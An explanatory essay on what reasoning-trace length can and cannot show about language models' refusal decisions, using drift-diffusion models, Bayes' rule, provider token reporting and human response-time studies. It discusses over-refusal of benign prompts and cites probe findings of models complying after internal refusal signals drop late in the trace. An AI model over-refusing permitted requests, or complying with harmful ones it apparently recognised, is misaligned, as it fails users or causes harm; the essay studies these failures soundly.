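# What reasoning length can and cannot reveal about a model's safety decisions

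## What a reasoning-token count is and what it is asked to show

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens in the trace is the trace length. When a request is harmful or looks as if it might be, the model's safety decision is whether its final answer refuses or complies. Trace length is one of the few things about how a model reaches that decision that are easy to measure, so people are tempted to treat it as evidence of whether the model refused or complied by reflex, by deliberation, or by writing up a choice it had already made.

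Suppose a user asks how thieves get through a common make of bicycle lock. On one run, the model writes a 60-token reasoning trace, which notes that the question concerns theft, and refuses. On a second run with the same prompt, it writes a 900-token trace, which notes that the user may own such a lock and that the weakness may be public knowledge, but that step-by-step instructions would be less acceptable. It then answers in general terms. This example is invented, but real models do diverge in this way. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to four openly available reasoning models, generated five traces for each prompt, and then sampled five answers from each trace. Every model had some prompts on which one trace led to refusal and another to compliance. Answers sampled from the same trace showed almost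 no such variation.

A chat model that writes no reasoning trace has to make its safety decision before the first word of its answer. In a reasoning model, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, the decision could happen at the end of the prompt, anywhere in the trace, or at the transition from trace to answer. That is why the trace attracts so much interest and why its length looks informative.

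The two bicycle-lock answers also illustrate the two ways a safety decision can go wrong. The first run is an over-refusal if the request was harmless, and the second is harmful compliance if the model should have refused. Evaluators need both error rates, because a model that refused everything would never comply with a harmful request but would be useless. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) measured how often a model answered 2,500 harmful prompts and how often it refused 2,885 benign ones. Four automatic classifiers read only the final answer, not the trace. Where the analysis needed a yes-or-no label, an answer counted as a refusal if at least three of the four classifiers called it one, so an even split counted as compliance.

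Treating the outcome as either compliance or refusal simplifies it somewhat. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study that sorts refusals by kind, models complied fully with 17% of requests and partially with another 4%. A separate safety filter blocked a further 2% and returned an error. Trace length could not explain those outcomes because the filter produced them.

### What providers report

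With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, a researcher can print the reasoning trace and count its tokens. The big commercial providers withhold the trace. OpenAI states in its current developer guide that its interface does not return the reasoning text. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace, and customers get either a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newer models, an empty field. Google returns only summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning.

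All three companies still charge for the hidden text and report its length. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* lists 148 output tokens, of which 128 are reasoning, so the customer could read 20 at most. The example in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* has 312 reasoning tokens out of 348. The reasoning counts cover only the raw trace, not the prompt, the answer or the summary. Counting the words of a summary would measure how briefly a second model condensed the trace.

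The total output-token count is also a poor substitute. In July 2026 a developer posting as Ben_B, who runs chess games between language models, reported in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that one call had returned a four-character chess move and a bill for 466,818 output tokens, while the reasoning-token field read 21,064. By the developer's own timers, the larger figure would have required about 2,000 tokens a second for almost four minutes, whereas the reasoning field implied a steady 60 to 92 tokens a second across 715 calls. OpenAI's staff escalated the report, and the thread contains no confirmed cause, but the timings are good evidence that the reasoning field was reliable. They also show that when generation speed is roughly constant, a token count approximates generation time.

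A reported zero can be a true value, since Anthropic's models may skip the trace on a request that seems simple, or it can be an artefact of the services the data passed through. *AI4Fire* (2026), a benchmark of language models on wildfire tasks, reports a median of zero reasoning tokens for every Claude model. However, the requests went through a gateway that may drop or translate settings, and according to the paper, the zeros do not establish that reasoning was off. Amazon's Bedrock service reported no reasoning counts for the open-weight models in that benchmark. If someone later enters a missing count as zero, the model will appear to have answered without reasoning.

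Token caps cut long traces short. The AI4Fire requests allowed 1,536 tokens in total, and on 61 tool-use items Gemini 3.1 Pro used nearly all of them without reaching its answer line. For those items, the count reflects the limit, and we don't know how long the trace would have been without it.

Reasoning length also depends on settings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each let customers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, and the defaults differ between models. Anthropic describes its control as soft guidance that doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens. The same request could therefore use 60 reasoning tokens at low effort and 900 at high effort, and a comparison that mixed the two would reflect the difference in settings.

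Finally, customers cannot check the reasoning-token count. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a provider could overstate the count without changing the hidden text, and calls for audits that work without access to the trace. The paper does not document a provider doing this. For research on safety decisions, accidental miscounting is probably the greater worry, and researchers can avoid it by using open-weight models.

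### Three readings and three questions

People use the count because it is often all they have, and because there is a respectable case that it carries information. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) uses trace length to measure reasoning effort in content moderation, where a model must pick which of two posts more likely breaks a hate speech policy. The hope is that unusually long traces could flag cases that a human moderator should review. This would work as long as length increases with difficulty, even if it doesn't reveal how the model reached its verdict.

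Most readings of trace length go further and treat it as evidence of how the model reached its decision. A short trace before a refusal looks like a reflex, a trained reaction to an alarming word, while a long one looks like deliberation. When a long trace ends in a harmful answer, the model seems to have known better, because it had room to recognize the danger and presumably did. Davidson notes that computer scientists have borrowed psychology's distinction between System 1 (fast, automatic thinking) and System 2 (slow, effortful thinking) and applied the second label to reasoning models as a class. Ri and colleagues describe a general belief that the more deliberative mode should make models safer, because the model can use the trace to consider whether its planned answer breaks its principles.

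These readings conflate three questions that a count might help answer: how hard the case was, when the outcome was settled, and what kind of process settled it.

Trace length is best supported as a measure of difficulty, but even there it is weak evidence about a single decision. Davidson found that the time people took over a pair of posts and the length of a model's trace on the same pair correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19, though the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when he averaged over pairs with similar kinds of offensive language. Part of the weakness must come from the human times, which vary a great deal from person to person. But someone who wants to know why a model complied with one request has only one trace to go on, so the averages will not help much.

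A token count records where the trace stopped, but not when the model's decision was fixed. The outcome of a 900-token trace might have been open until token 850, or it might have been fixed at token 5, with the remaining tokens adding reasons for it. An early decision is a real possibility, since Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal before the model had written any visible reasoning.

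Even if we knew when the outcome was settled, we could not be sure how the model reached it. An outcome that stays open until late might depend on a consideration that the model weighed late, but it might equally depend on chance. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so an unlucky phrase near the end can change the answer without any real deliberation. A uniform outcome also does not prove that the trace played no part in the decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that a model could make its decision during the trace and still reach the same outcome every time.

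The "knew better" reading makes a fairly strong claim about process, and there is evidence that something like it occurs. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether it is going to refuse. In some models that did badly on safety tests, the estimate stayed high through most of the trace and then fell abruptly at the last tokens, and the model complied. It is debatable whether a high probe score amounts to knowing. The researchers found this pattern by looking inside the model, after rescaling every trace to run from 0 to 100 so that they could compare long and short ones, which removed length from the analysis.

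### Reasoning backwards from length

Inferring that a model deliberated because its trace was long is an example of reverse inference, which means reasoning back from a measurement to the mental process that produced it. In *Fairness is intuitive*, a commentary on an economics paper of the same name, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) object that "intuitive" may mean "fast," but this would not imply that "fast" means "intuitive."

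Bayes' rule shows exactly what is missing. Let D stand for a decision that the model reached by deliberation, in the sense that the outcome depended on considerations weighed in the trace, and let L stand for a long trace. Then

$$P(D \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(L \mid D)\,P(D) + P(L \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

The claim that deliberation is usually long is about P(L | D), the probability of a long trace given deliberation, but people want to know P(D | L), the probability that the model deliberated given a long trace. To calculate the second from the first, we also need to know how common deliberation is and how often a trace is long without it.

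In a hypothetical set of 1,000 safety decisions, the model deliberated in 200. Of those 200 decisions, 80% have long traces. So do 40% of the other 800, perhaps because the model has learned to review the rules in writing every time it refuses.

| | Long trace | Short trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberated | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Did not deliberate | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

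By assumption, deliberation usually produces a long trace in this example. Yet only 160 of the 480 long traces, or one in three, involved deliberation. A long trace raises the probability of deliberation from 20% to 33%, but concluding that the model deliberated would still be wrong two times out of three. A short trace lowers the probability to about 8%.

The result is sensitive to the 40% figure. If only 5% of the undeliberated decisions had long traces, there would be 40 of them against the same 160 deliberated ones, and a long trace would indicate deliberation four times out of five. So trace length can in principle be good evidence of deliberation, depending on how often a model writes at length about something already settled. Measuring that rate requires a way to identify which decisions were settled early that doesn't rely on trace length, however many traces are collected.

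Myrseth and Wollbrant ask the corresponding question about short times, which is when we may infer intuition from speed. They answer that a response would have to be fast enough to rule out deliberation, or at least make it improbable, and that judging this requires absolute times as well as relative ones. The paper they criticise studied the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say. Fair divisions took 38.4 seconds on average and selfish ones 48.5, and the paper concluded that fairness was the intuitive response. But 38 seconds is ample time to think. The fair group may have deliberated less, or the selfish group may have changed their minds twice. The bicycle-lock traces raise the same difficulty. Sixty tokens is far fewer than 900, but it is enough for a model to weigh a reason and act on it in a sentence or two.

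Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about what response times reveal about people's decisions, so their work is a natural source of methods. A response time, like a token count, is a single number recorded at the end of a hidden process, and researchers have used it as a proxy for things as different as implicit associations and the accessibility of an attitude. They learned early that it includes more than deliberation; Davidson also lists perception, reading, attention and the movement of the hand. Trace length is similarly mixed, because a model often begins by restating the request, and those tokens count too. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which treats reasoning tokens as the counterpart of human response time, removed the effect of prompt length from both measures before comparing them. In its data, longer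 items took people longer, with a correlation of 0.669. Response-time researchers also have formal models, above all the drift-diffusion model, that separate the clarity of a case from the caution of the person deciding it. Many confident claims in their field about fast and slow choices were later overturned or scaled back. Researchers can return an open-weight model to the same moment a hundred times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, which psychologists could never do with a person.

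## What a decision time means in the drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model is the standard mathematical account of how long people take to choose between two options. Psychologists apply it mostly to quick judgements, such as whether a word was on a list or whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. (It is unrelated to the diffusion models that generate images.) The decision-maker accumulates noisy evidence until the total favours one option strongly enough, then chooses that option. If we set partial compliance aside, a safety decision is also a choice between two options, to refuse or comply, so we can ask what a short or long decision time would mean if language models decided this way. Several common-sense readings of decision times are wrong even in this model, where we know exactly how every decision is made.

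### Building the model

Suppose that a request is harmful and that refusing is the right choice. There are two boundaries, one at 0 and the other at a. The running total of evidence starts between them, at z. If it reaches a first, the decision-maker refuses, and if it reaches 0 first, the decision-maker complies. In each short interval Δt the total moves by vΔt, a steady push in one direction, plus a random amount that averages zero and has variance Δt. Over a longer stretch this adds up to

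$$X(t) = z + vt + B(t)$$

where X(t) is the total at time t and B(t) is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The decision time is the moment when X(t) first touches a boundary. The size of the noise, a variance of 1 per unit of time, is a convention. As Alexandrowicz (2018), in *The diffusion model visualizer*, explains, researchers have to fix it at some value, and their choice only rescales the other parameters. The times in this section are therefore in arbitrary units, not seconds.

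The drift rate, v, measures how clear the case is. When v is large, the total moves almost straight to the correct boundary, and when v is near zero, the decision-maker is close to guessing. The boundary separation, a, measures caution, because with a wider gap the decision-maker needs more evidence before choosing. The starting point, z, represents any initial bias toward one choice, because a total that starts near one boundary needs little evidence to reach it. The response time that psychologists record is the decision time plus the non-decision time, which people spend taking in the question and moving a finger to the key.

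Experiments support these interpretations reasonably well. In the studies Alexandrowicz reviews, instructions to avoid mistakes raised the estimated boundary separation, harder stimuli lowered the drift rate, and a reward for one of the two responses moved the starting point. Having to press the key three times instead of once raised the estimated non-decision time.

The estimates are less clean than that list suggests. *Vision for the blind* (Smith and Lilburn, 2020) discusses a blinded test in which 17 teams of researchers received 14 data sets, each with two conditions, and had to work out whether the experimenters had changed people's caution, their bias, the difficulty of the task, some combination, or nothing. The teams were generally successful, but many also reported a change in non-decision time, which the experimenters had not meant to alter. Inferences from the full diffusion model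 were right 73% of the time, or up to 93% when false alarms about non-decision time were left out. Smith and Lilburn attribute these false alarms to the task, which used moving dots. People seem to need about 400 milliseconds to perceive the overall direction of motion, so the evidence strengthens gradually, whereas in the standard model it starts at full strength. A version with a gradual onset fitted the data better.

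If the total starts exactly halfway between the boundaries, at z = a/2, two short formulas give the accuracy and the mean decision time:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-va}} \qquad\qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{2v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{2}\right)$$

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) proves both formulas, with the boundaries at −b and b, so its b is a/2. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(va/2), rises from 0 towards 1 as va grows, and equals the share of correct choices minus the share of errors. On average, the total finishes (a/2)tanh(va/2) from its starting point, in the correct direction. It drifts that way at speed v, so dividing the distance by v gives the average decision time in the second formula.

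With v = 1 and a = 2, the decision-maker is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units on average. If the case becomes less clear and v falls to 0.5, accuracy drops to 73% and the mean time rises to 0.92. If instead the decision-maker becomes more cautious and a rises to 3, accuracy rises to 95% and the mean time to 1.36. Both changes make decisions longer, but the first lowers accuracy and the second raises it. A study that compares clear cases with unclear ones could therefore find that long decisions contain more mistakes, while a study that compares the same cases at two levels of caution could find that taking longer prevents mistakes.

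### One average time, several processes

Drift rate and boundary separation can also offset each other, so a decision-maker with a high drift rate and widely separated boundaries can take as long as one with a low drift rate and narrowly separated boundaries. A third can take the same total time by deciding quickly and spending the rest on processes other than the decision.

| Drift rate | Boundary separation | Non-decision time | Mean total time | Correct |
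|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 1 | 2.27 | 0 | 0.92 | 91% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 98% |

The decision-maker in the first row is moderately cautious and faces unclear cases. The one in the second row is somewhat more cautious and faces clearer cases. In the third row, the cases are very clear, and nearly half the time is spent on something other than choosing. All three have the same average time of 0.92, so the average alone cannot distinguish them.

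Without non-decision time, accuracy and mean time together determine both v and a, because they give the ratio and the product of the two parameters. The share of correct choices minus the share of errors, divided by the mean time, equals 2v/a, which is 0.50 in the first row and 0.88 in the second. The logarithm of the odds of a correct choice equals va, which is 1 in the first row and 2.27 in the second.

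Echenique and colleagues base their estimation method on this kind of ratio. They tested it on data from 100 people who had repeatedly chosen between an immediate sum of money and ten dollars later. They fitted two models to each person's first 100 choices, one with decision times and one without, and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The model that used decision times was wrong 6.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the one that used choices alone. The improvement is modest, but it shows that decision times can carry information about preferences that choices don't.

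Ignoring non-decision time distorts the estimates. For the third row, the same two formulas give a drift rate of 1.45 and a boundary separation of 2.77, when both are actually 2. This makes the decision-maker look more cautious, and the case less clear, than they are. Estimating non-decision time as well requires a third measurement. The EZ diffusion model, a simplified version, uses the variance of the response times alongside their mean and the accuracy. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* (van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove, 2016) tested it against the full model. All of these methods need many decisions on comparable cases, because a single decision time, or a single 900-token trace, fits almost any combination of parameters.

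### Why mistakes take as long as correct choices

In the basic model, where evidence starts midway between the two boundaries and the drift rate is the same for every decision, errors and correct choices have the same distribution of decision times. The time a mistake took therefore doesn't show whether it came from carelessness or struggle.

To see why, take any path that leads to a correct choice at time t and reflect it about the midpoint. The mirror image leads to an error at exactly the same moment. If there were no drift, the two paths would be equally likely. Adding a drift of v multiplies the likelihood of a path that covers a net distance x in time t by exp(vx − v²t/2). The correct path covers a distance of a/2 and its mirror image covers −a/2, so the correct path is more likely by a factor of

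$$\frac{\exp(va/2 - v^2t/2)}{\exp(-va/2 - v^2t/2)} = e^{va}$$

The time t cancels, so a correct choice is e^{va} times as likely as an error whether the decision-maker stops after 0.2 units or after 2. With v = 0.5 and a = 2, the odds are 2.7 to 1, which is the 73% accuracy in the first row of the table. In this model, the speed of a particular decision gives no information about whether it was right.

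Psychologists have extended the model since first adopting it because real errors often differ in speed from correct choices. *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability* (Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth, 2026) describes the usual observation that errors are slower when the task is difficult and people are trying to be accurate. Alexandrowicz cites work in which errors were slower than correct responses at intermediate levels of accuracy but faster at the extremes. Echenique and colleagues associate fast errors with difficult tasks, which is roughly the opposite of the usual observation. Psychologists account for both slow and fast errors by letting one of the model's parameters vary from one decision to the next.

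### Slow errors from a mixture of clear and unclear cases

Suppose that a = 2 and that the start is central, but half of the cases are clear, with v = 2, and the other half are unclear, with v = 0.25. Out of 1,000 decisions we would expect:

| | Mean time | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 clear cases | 0.48 | 491 | 9 |
| 500 unclear cases | 0.98 | 311 | 189 |

Errors take as long as correct choices among the clear cases, and also among the unclear ones. But 189 of the 198 errors come from unclear cases, which are slow, while most of the correct choices come from clear cases, which are fast. So across all cases, errors take 0.96 units on average and correct choices take 0.68.

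The decision-maker in this example never argues itself into complying. An evaluator who pooled 1,000 requests of this kind might suspect that it did, because harmful compliance might well follow longer reasoning than correct refusal. The difference would vanish if the evaluator compared decisions on equally clear requests.

### Fast errors from a varying start

Now keep the drift rate at 1 and the boundary separation at 2, and let the starting point vary instead. On half of the occasions the total starts at 0.4, close to the wrong boundary, and on the other half at 1.6, close to the right one. For a start that isn't central we need a separate formula for the mean time of each outcome. For decisions that end at the lower boundary, which is the wrong one here, it is

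$$E[T \mid \text{lower}] = \frac{1}{v}\Big[a\coth(va) - (a-z)\coth\big(v(a-z)\big)\Big]$$

where coth is 1/tanh. For the upper boundary, z replaces a − z. These means follow from the full distributions of decision times that Alexandrowicz gives.

A decision that starts at 0.4 is close to the wrong boundary and far from the correct one. Errors from this start take 0.34 units on average, and correct choices take 1.02. From a start of 1.6, errors average 1.02 units and correct choices average 0.34. Of 500 decisions that start at 0.4, 220 end in error, compared with 11 of 500 that start at 1.6. Nearly all the errors are therefore quick, and they average 0.37 units. The correct choices include 280 slow ones and 489 quick ones, and together they average 0.59 units.

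A fast error can therefore result from a starting point too close to the wrong boundary. The opening sentence of a reasoning trace might shift the starting point in this way. The two bicycle-lock traces had the same prompt but opened differently, so they may have started with different biases.

### Is the variation in drift real?

Some psychologists distrust varying drift as an explanation for slow errors because it explains them so neatly. Roger Ratcliff, who brought the diffusion model into psychology, added the variation because the basic version could not produce slow errors. When researchers fit the model to data, they represent the variation with one extra parameter, η, the standard deviation of the drift rate across trials. This parameter doesn't specify what makes the drift rate vary.

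Sun and colleagues describe the dispute. Jones and Dzhafarov showed that if the model's parameters can vary without restriction, it can match virtually any data, so no experiment could refute it. Defenders reply that hardly anyone uses the model without restrictions, and that the strength of evidence does vary, since some words are more memorable than others. In one experiment, people judged whether a display contained more or fewer than 50 asterisks, and the estimates of η were larger in conditions where the number of asterisks varied more. In another, people saw the same stimuli twice, far apart, and did not perform identically, which suggests that their attention fluctuated too.

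Sun and colleagues then tried to replace η with measured causes. They used recordings from 132 people who had each spent 20 sessions studying words and later judging whether they had seen a given word before. For studied words, misses took 253 milliseconds longer than correct answers, so the data contained slow errors to explain. They estimated the drift rate on each trial from the word's frequency in English, the time since the person had studied it, whether the person had already recalled it, and the brain's electrical activity. If η stands for real differences between trials, it should shrink as these measurements account for those differences.

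η fell almost to zero in simulated data, where varying drift was the only cause of slow errors, but it barely changed in the real data. The measurements still greatly improved the model's fit, and for studied words they accounted for variation in drift equal to 81% of what the standard model had attributed to η. Sun and colleagues conclude that something other than varying drift produced part of the slow-error pattern, and that the model was attributing this part to η. Possible causes include boundaries that close in over time, so that late decisions rest on less evidence, and competition in which each option suppresses the other.

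This is good evidence against treating η as a direct measure of how much cases differ. Cases may still differ, and Sun and colleagues say explicitly that evidence does vary. The question also remains open, because earlier experiments by Ratcliff and others, which also used brain recordings, did find a large fall in η. Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their own larger data set and better fitting method.

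The extra parameters can also make it harder to detect real differences between groups. Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues used the full model, with all its sources of variation, to simulate experiments with 10 to 50 people per group and 50 to 200 decisions per person. The EZ model, which leaves out all of these sources of variation, detected group differences in drift rate and boundary separation more often than the full model did, even though the full model had generated the data. With limited data, the extra parameters mostly made the estimates noisier. Fitting the full model to trace lengths would take a great many traces for each kind of request.

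### A prior lean without a second process

People often choose differently when they have to decide quickly. The diffusion model predicts this kind of shift with only one process. A common explanation uses two, with the fast System 1 determining the choice under time pressure because the slow System 2 has no time to override it. Experiments on whether generosity is intuitive rely on this two-process reasoning.

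Take a harmless request that sounds dangerous, so that complying is the right choice, and let the upper boundary stand for complying and the lower one for refusing. The evidence favours complying, with v = 1. But the decision-maker leans towards refusal and starts only 30% of the way up from the refusal boundary. With noise of unit size, the formula that Alexandrowicz gives for the probability of ending at the lower boundary is

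$$P(\text{lower}) = \frac{e^{-2vz}-e^{-2va}}{1-e^{-2va}}$$

If the boundary separation shrinks while the drift rate and the relative starting point stay the same, the results are:

| Boundary separation | Refusals | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 2.44 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 48% | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.06 |

Halving the separation from 2 to 1 raises refusals from 29% to 48%, even though the decision-maker accumulates the same evidence at the same rate. When the boundaries are close together, the decision-maker stops before the evidence has had time to outweigh the initial lean towards refusing. As the separation shrinks towards zero, the effect of the evidence vanishes and refusals approach 70%, because the starting point is 70% of the way from the complying boundary to the refusing one. An observer who saw a hurried decision-maker over-refuse almost half the time, and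 a patient one much less often, might easily mistake this for an instinct to refuse that reflection corrects.

Some of the extra refusals would occur even without the lean. With a central start, halving the separation from 2 to 1 would still raise errors from 12% to 27%, because deciding on less evidence produces more mistakes of every kind. To attribute a shift to the lean, we would need to check that hurrying has a different effect when the lean and the evidence point the same way.

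The lean affects the timing even when caution is fixed. When the separation is 2, the refusals in this example take 0.49 units on average and the compliant answers take 0.96. The choice that the decision-maker leaned towards is faster, as the two-process account would also predict. One could reasonably reply that some people use "intuition" to mean only a prior lean. In that case there is little to argue about, but the times don't support the further claim that a separate, faster kind of thinking produced the choice.

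Psychologists have a version of the diffusion model with two processes, and it shows what sort of evidence would support a two-process account. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* (Janczyk, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) reviews its use in experiments where an irrelevant feature of the stimulus suggests a response. In the Simon task, for example, people may have to press a left-hand key for the letter H and a right-hand key for S, ignoring where on the screen the letter appears. They are slower and make more mistakes when an H appears on the right. In the model, a controlled route accumulates evidence from the letter at a steady rate, while an automatic route responds to the letter's position with a pulse that rises and then fades. The model adds the two together, along with noise. When the automatic route favors the wrong key, early responses are especially error-prone,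 and slower ones are more accurate.

The second route needed more evidence than fast errors. The model also includes a variable starting point, partly to account for fast errors that the two routes don't capture well. The evidence for the second route comes from experiments in which researchers control whether the irrelevant feature agrees with the relevant one and then compare whole distributions of response times. In the Simon task, the delay caused by disagreement shrinks among slower responses and sometimes even reverses, as one would expect if the automatic pulse had died away. In the Stroop task, where people name the colour in which a colour word is printed, the delay grows among slower responses. A comparable experiment on refusals would vary an alarming but irrelevant word in otherwise identical requests.

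### From seconds to tokens

Applying the diffusion model to reasoning traces means treating tokens as units of time. Some of the model's lessons carry over without any assumption about how language models work. If one average can hide three different processes in a model this simple, an average trace length can certainly hide as many in a language model. Pooling easy and hard requests can also make errors look slow, whether or not anything resembling drift exists. Estimating a drift rate or a boundary separation from trace lengths requires a stronger assumption, that a trace stops because accumulated evidence has reached a boundary.

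In the diffusion model, a decision ends when the evidence reaches a boundary, which, in Alexandrowicz's account, people set before each trial. A reasoning model stops by generating a marker that ends the trace. Training determines when it does so, and may have rewarded short traces, thorough ones, or ones that cite the rules before refusing. The model may have learned something like "stop when the case is clear enough" or, equally, "stop after checking each item in the policy". Developers' effort settings resemble a change in boundary separation because they change the length of traces, but they may alter what the model writes about as well as how much evidence it requires.

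Non-decision time in people is short and roughly the same from one trial to the next, so researchers can treat it as a constant delay. Its counterpart in a reasoning trace, such as restating the request or quoting a policy, probably takes many more tokens for some requests than for others. If a mention of theft causes a model to recite 300 tokens of rules, traces about bicycle locks will be 300 tokens longer than traces about bicycle pumps, and the difference might appear in a fitted diffusion model as lower clarity or greater caution. Smith and Lilburn's example suggests that it is easy to misidentify the non-decision part even with carefully timed button presses.

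The diffusion model also assumes that the noise in each step is independent of earlier steps, but every token in a reasoning trace depends on the text already written. A language model that has written "this is a request for help with a crime" will probably find supporting reasons more readily than opposing ones, so an early sentence can bias all the evidence that follows. A varying starting point captures part of this effect, but not the continuing influence of earlier text on later text.

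### Do traces integrate evidence at all?

These objections would matter less if traces combined evidence as the diffusion model assumes. Two groups of researchers have tested whether they do, using tasks in which the correct weight of every piece of evidence is known.

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven language models sequences of 20 to 60 letters, one letter per conversation turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. After the last letter, each model answered either immediately or after writing a reasoning trace, with the same history in both conditions. Every letter should count equally, and the researchers could estimate how much a target letter at each position actually moved the model's final preference.

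Xue and colleagues scored each answer by the probability that the model gave to the correct letter. When the models answered immediately, their average score was close to that of an uninformed guess, and worse than a guess in all but the two conditions with the largest relative margins between the targets. The last few letters also had far more influence on the answer than those in the middle. With a trace, the answers improved and influence was nearly equal across the whole sequence, as it would be if the models accumulated evidence accurately. In the traces examined closely, the models went back through the letters and wrote down running counts, and the final answer drew partly on those counts. Xue and colleagues interpret this as the trace constructing a count that the immediate answers lacked, but they chose these traces as illustrations and did not rule out that the model already had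 a count internally.

The stopping rule, however, did not look like the diffusion model's. In every model, trace length grew markedly with the number of letters. It depended much less on one target's margin over the other relative to the number of target letters, which is the closest thing in this task to the clarity of the case. Traces got only somewhat shorter as that margin grew. The equal weights are also evidence against a diffusion-style stopping rule. A model that worked through the letters in order and stopped once one target had a big enough lead would never reach some of the later letters, so those letters would have less influence on average. These models seem to have counted to the end of the list whatever the margin, so trace length mostly reflected the number of letters.

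The instructions to count nearly require this, and the models were fairly small, with at most 12 billion active parameters per token. A safety decision involves no list of items, but a longer request gives a model more to review, so the same effect could lengthen its trace without making the decision harder.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a task with more uncertainty. The player has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, with some buttons unavailable on each round, the player has to name the button that favours red. Because the researchers could calculate the best possible play, they could divide each player's shortfall into losses from pressing uninformative buttons and losses from drawing the wrong conclusion from the results.

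Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort. High effort reduced the losses from wrong conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, and the losses from poor choice of buttons by only 3.0. The researchers also fitted a model of memory in which a player can give too much weight to early results, too much to recent results, or equal weight to all of them. High effort usually moved the language models closer to equal weighting. It also made them better at using additional evidence, with success rates rising by an average of 40 points between games with 2 presses and games with 15. Like the letter-counting results, this suggests that longer traces can help a model combine evidence properly.

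The amount of text was a poor guide to the size of the benefit. At high effort, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when choosing a button to press and 2,000 to 5,000 when drawing its final conclusion. Yet conclusions improved more than button choices, so Guiomar and colleagues argue that a bigger token budget alone cannot explain the gains. The contrast is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the token counts come from one model and the improvements are averages over eight. In gpt-oss-20b, losses from poor button choices fell by about 6 points, twice the average. But it would still be hard to argue that the thousands of extra tokens improved its button choices proportionately.

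In one pair of traces, gpt-oss-20b reasoned about the same 15 button presses at low and high effort. The right answer was button A. At low effort, the model wrote three short sentences, noted that button C had come up red twice, and chose C, ignoring most of the evidence. At high effort, it listed and counted all 15 results. Button A had shown red on 3 of 4 presses (75%) and button C on 5 of 7 (71%), so it picked A.

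That conclusion is correct, but the method is not quite right. Bayes' rule compares how probable a button's results would be if it were the one that favours red with how probable they would be if it were an ordinary button. This ratio is about 1.17 for A and 0.76 for C, so A is the better choice, though it has only a 44% chance of being the right one when all four buttons are considered. Comparing percentages of red gives the same answer here, but in other games it would go badly wrong. It would rank a button that showed red on its only press above one that showed red on 9 presses out of 10, even though the second is far more likely to be the one that favours red. So even when a trace shows the model gathering all the evidence, the model may weigh that evidence by a faulty rule.

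More than half of the high-effort trace also comes after the model first settled on A. In that part, the model restated the instructions, considered whether the special button might favour green, listed and counted all 15 results again, estimated how easily chance could have produced them, and chose A again. If the outcome was already fixed when the first count ended, most of the trace's length was closer to non-decision time than to deliberation.

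## Human decision times observed without time limits

Inferring from a short reasoning trace that a model refused by reflex closely resembles an earlier inference in research on human generosity. Some economists and psychologists noticed that people who share money tend to decide faster than people who keep it, and concluded that people share intuitively and act selfishly after calculation. The researchers recorded how long participants took to decide, in most studies without a time limit and in the rest with one that participants rarely reached.

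### Fast givers in the public goods game

The best-known example is *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, which David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published in 2012. Much of their evidence came from the public goods game. Four strangers each receive 40 units of money and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among the four, whatever each of them put in. A player who contributes g₁ while the others contribute g₂, g₃ and g₄ therefore earns

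$$\pi_1 = 40 - g_1 + 0.5\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)$$

| | You earn | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone contributes 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Everyone but you contributes 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Only you contribute 40 | 20 | 60 |

Each unit you contribute returns only half a unit to you, so you always earn more by keeping it. But it also gives half a unit to each of the other three players, so the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

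Rand, Greene and Nowak found that faster players contributed more. They took this as a sign that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them greedier. In *Fairness is intuitive*, Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion from the dictator game, an inference that Myrseth and Wollbrant later criticised. Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues used a large sample from the general population of Denmark. Fair divisions were still faster after they controlled for cognitive ability and each person's general response speed. The pattern was so similar across social groups that they described a predisposition to fairness as a general human trait.

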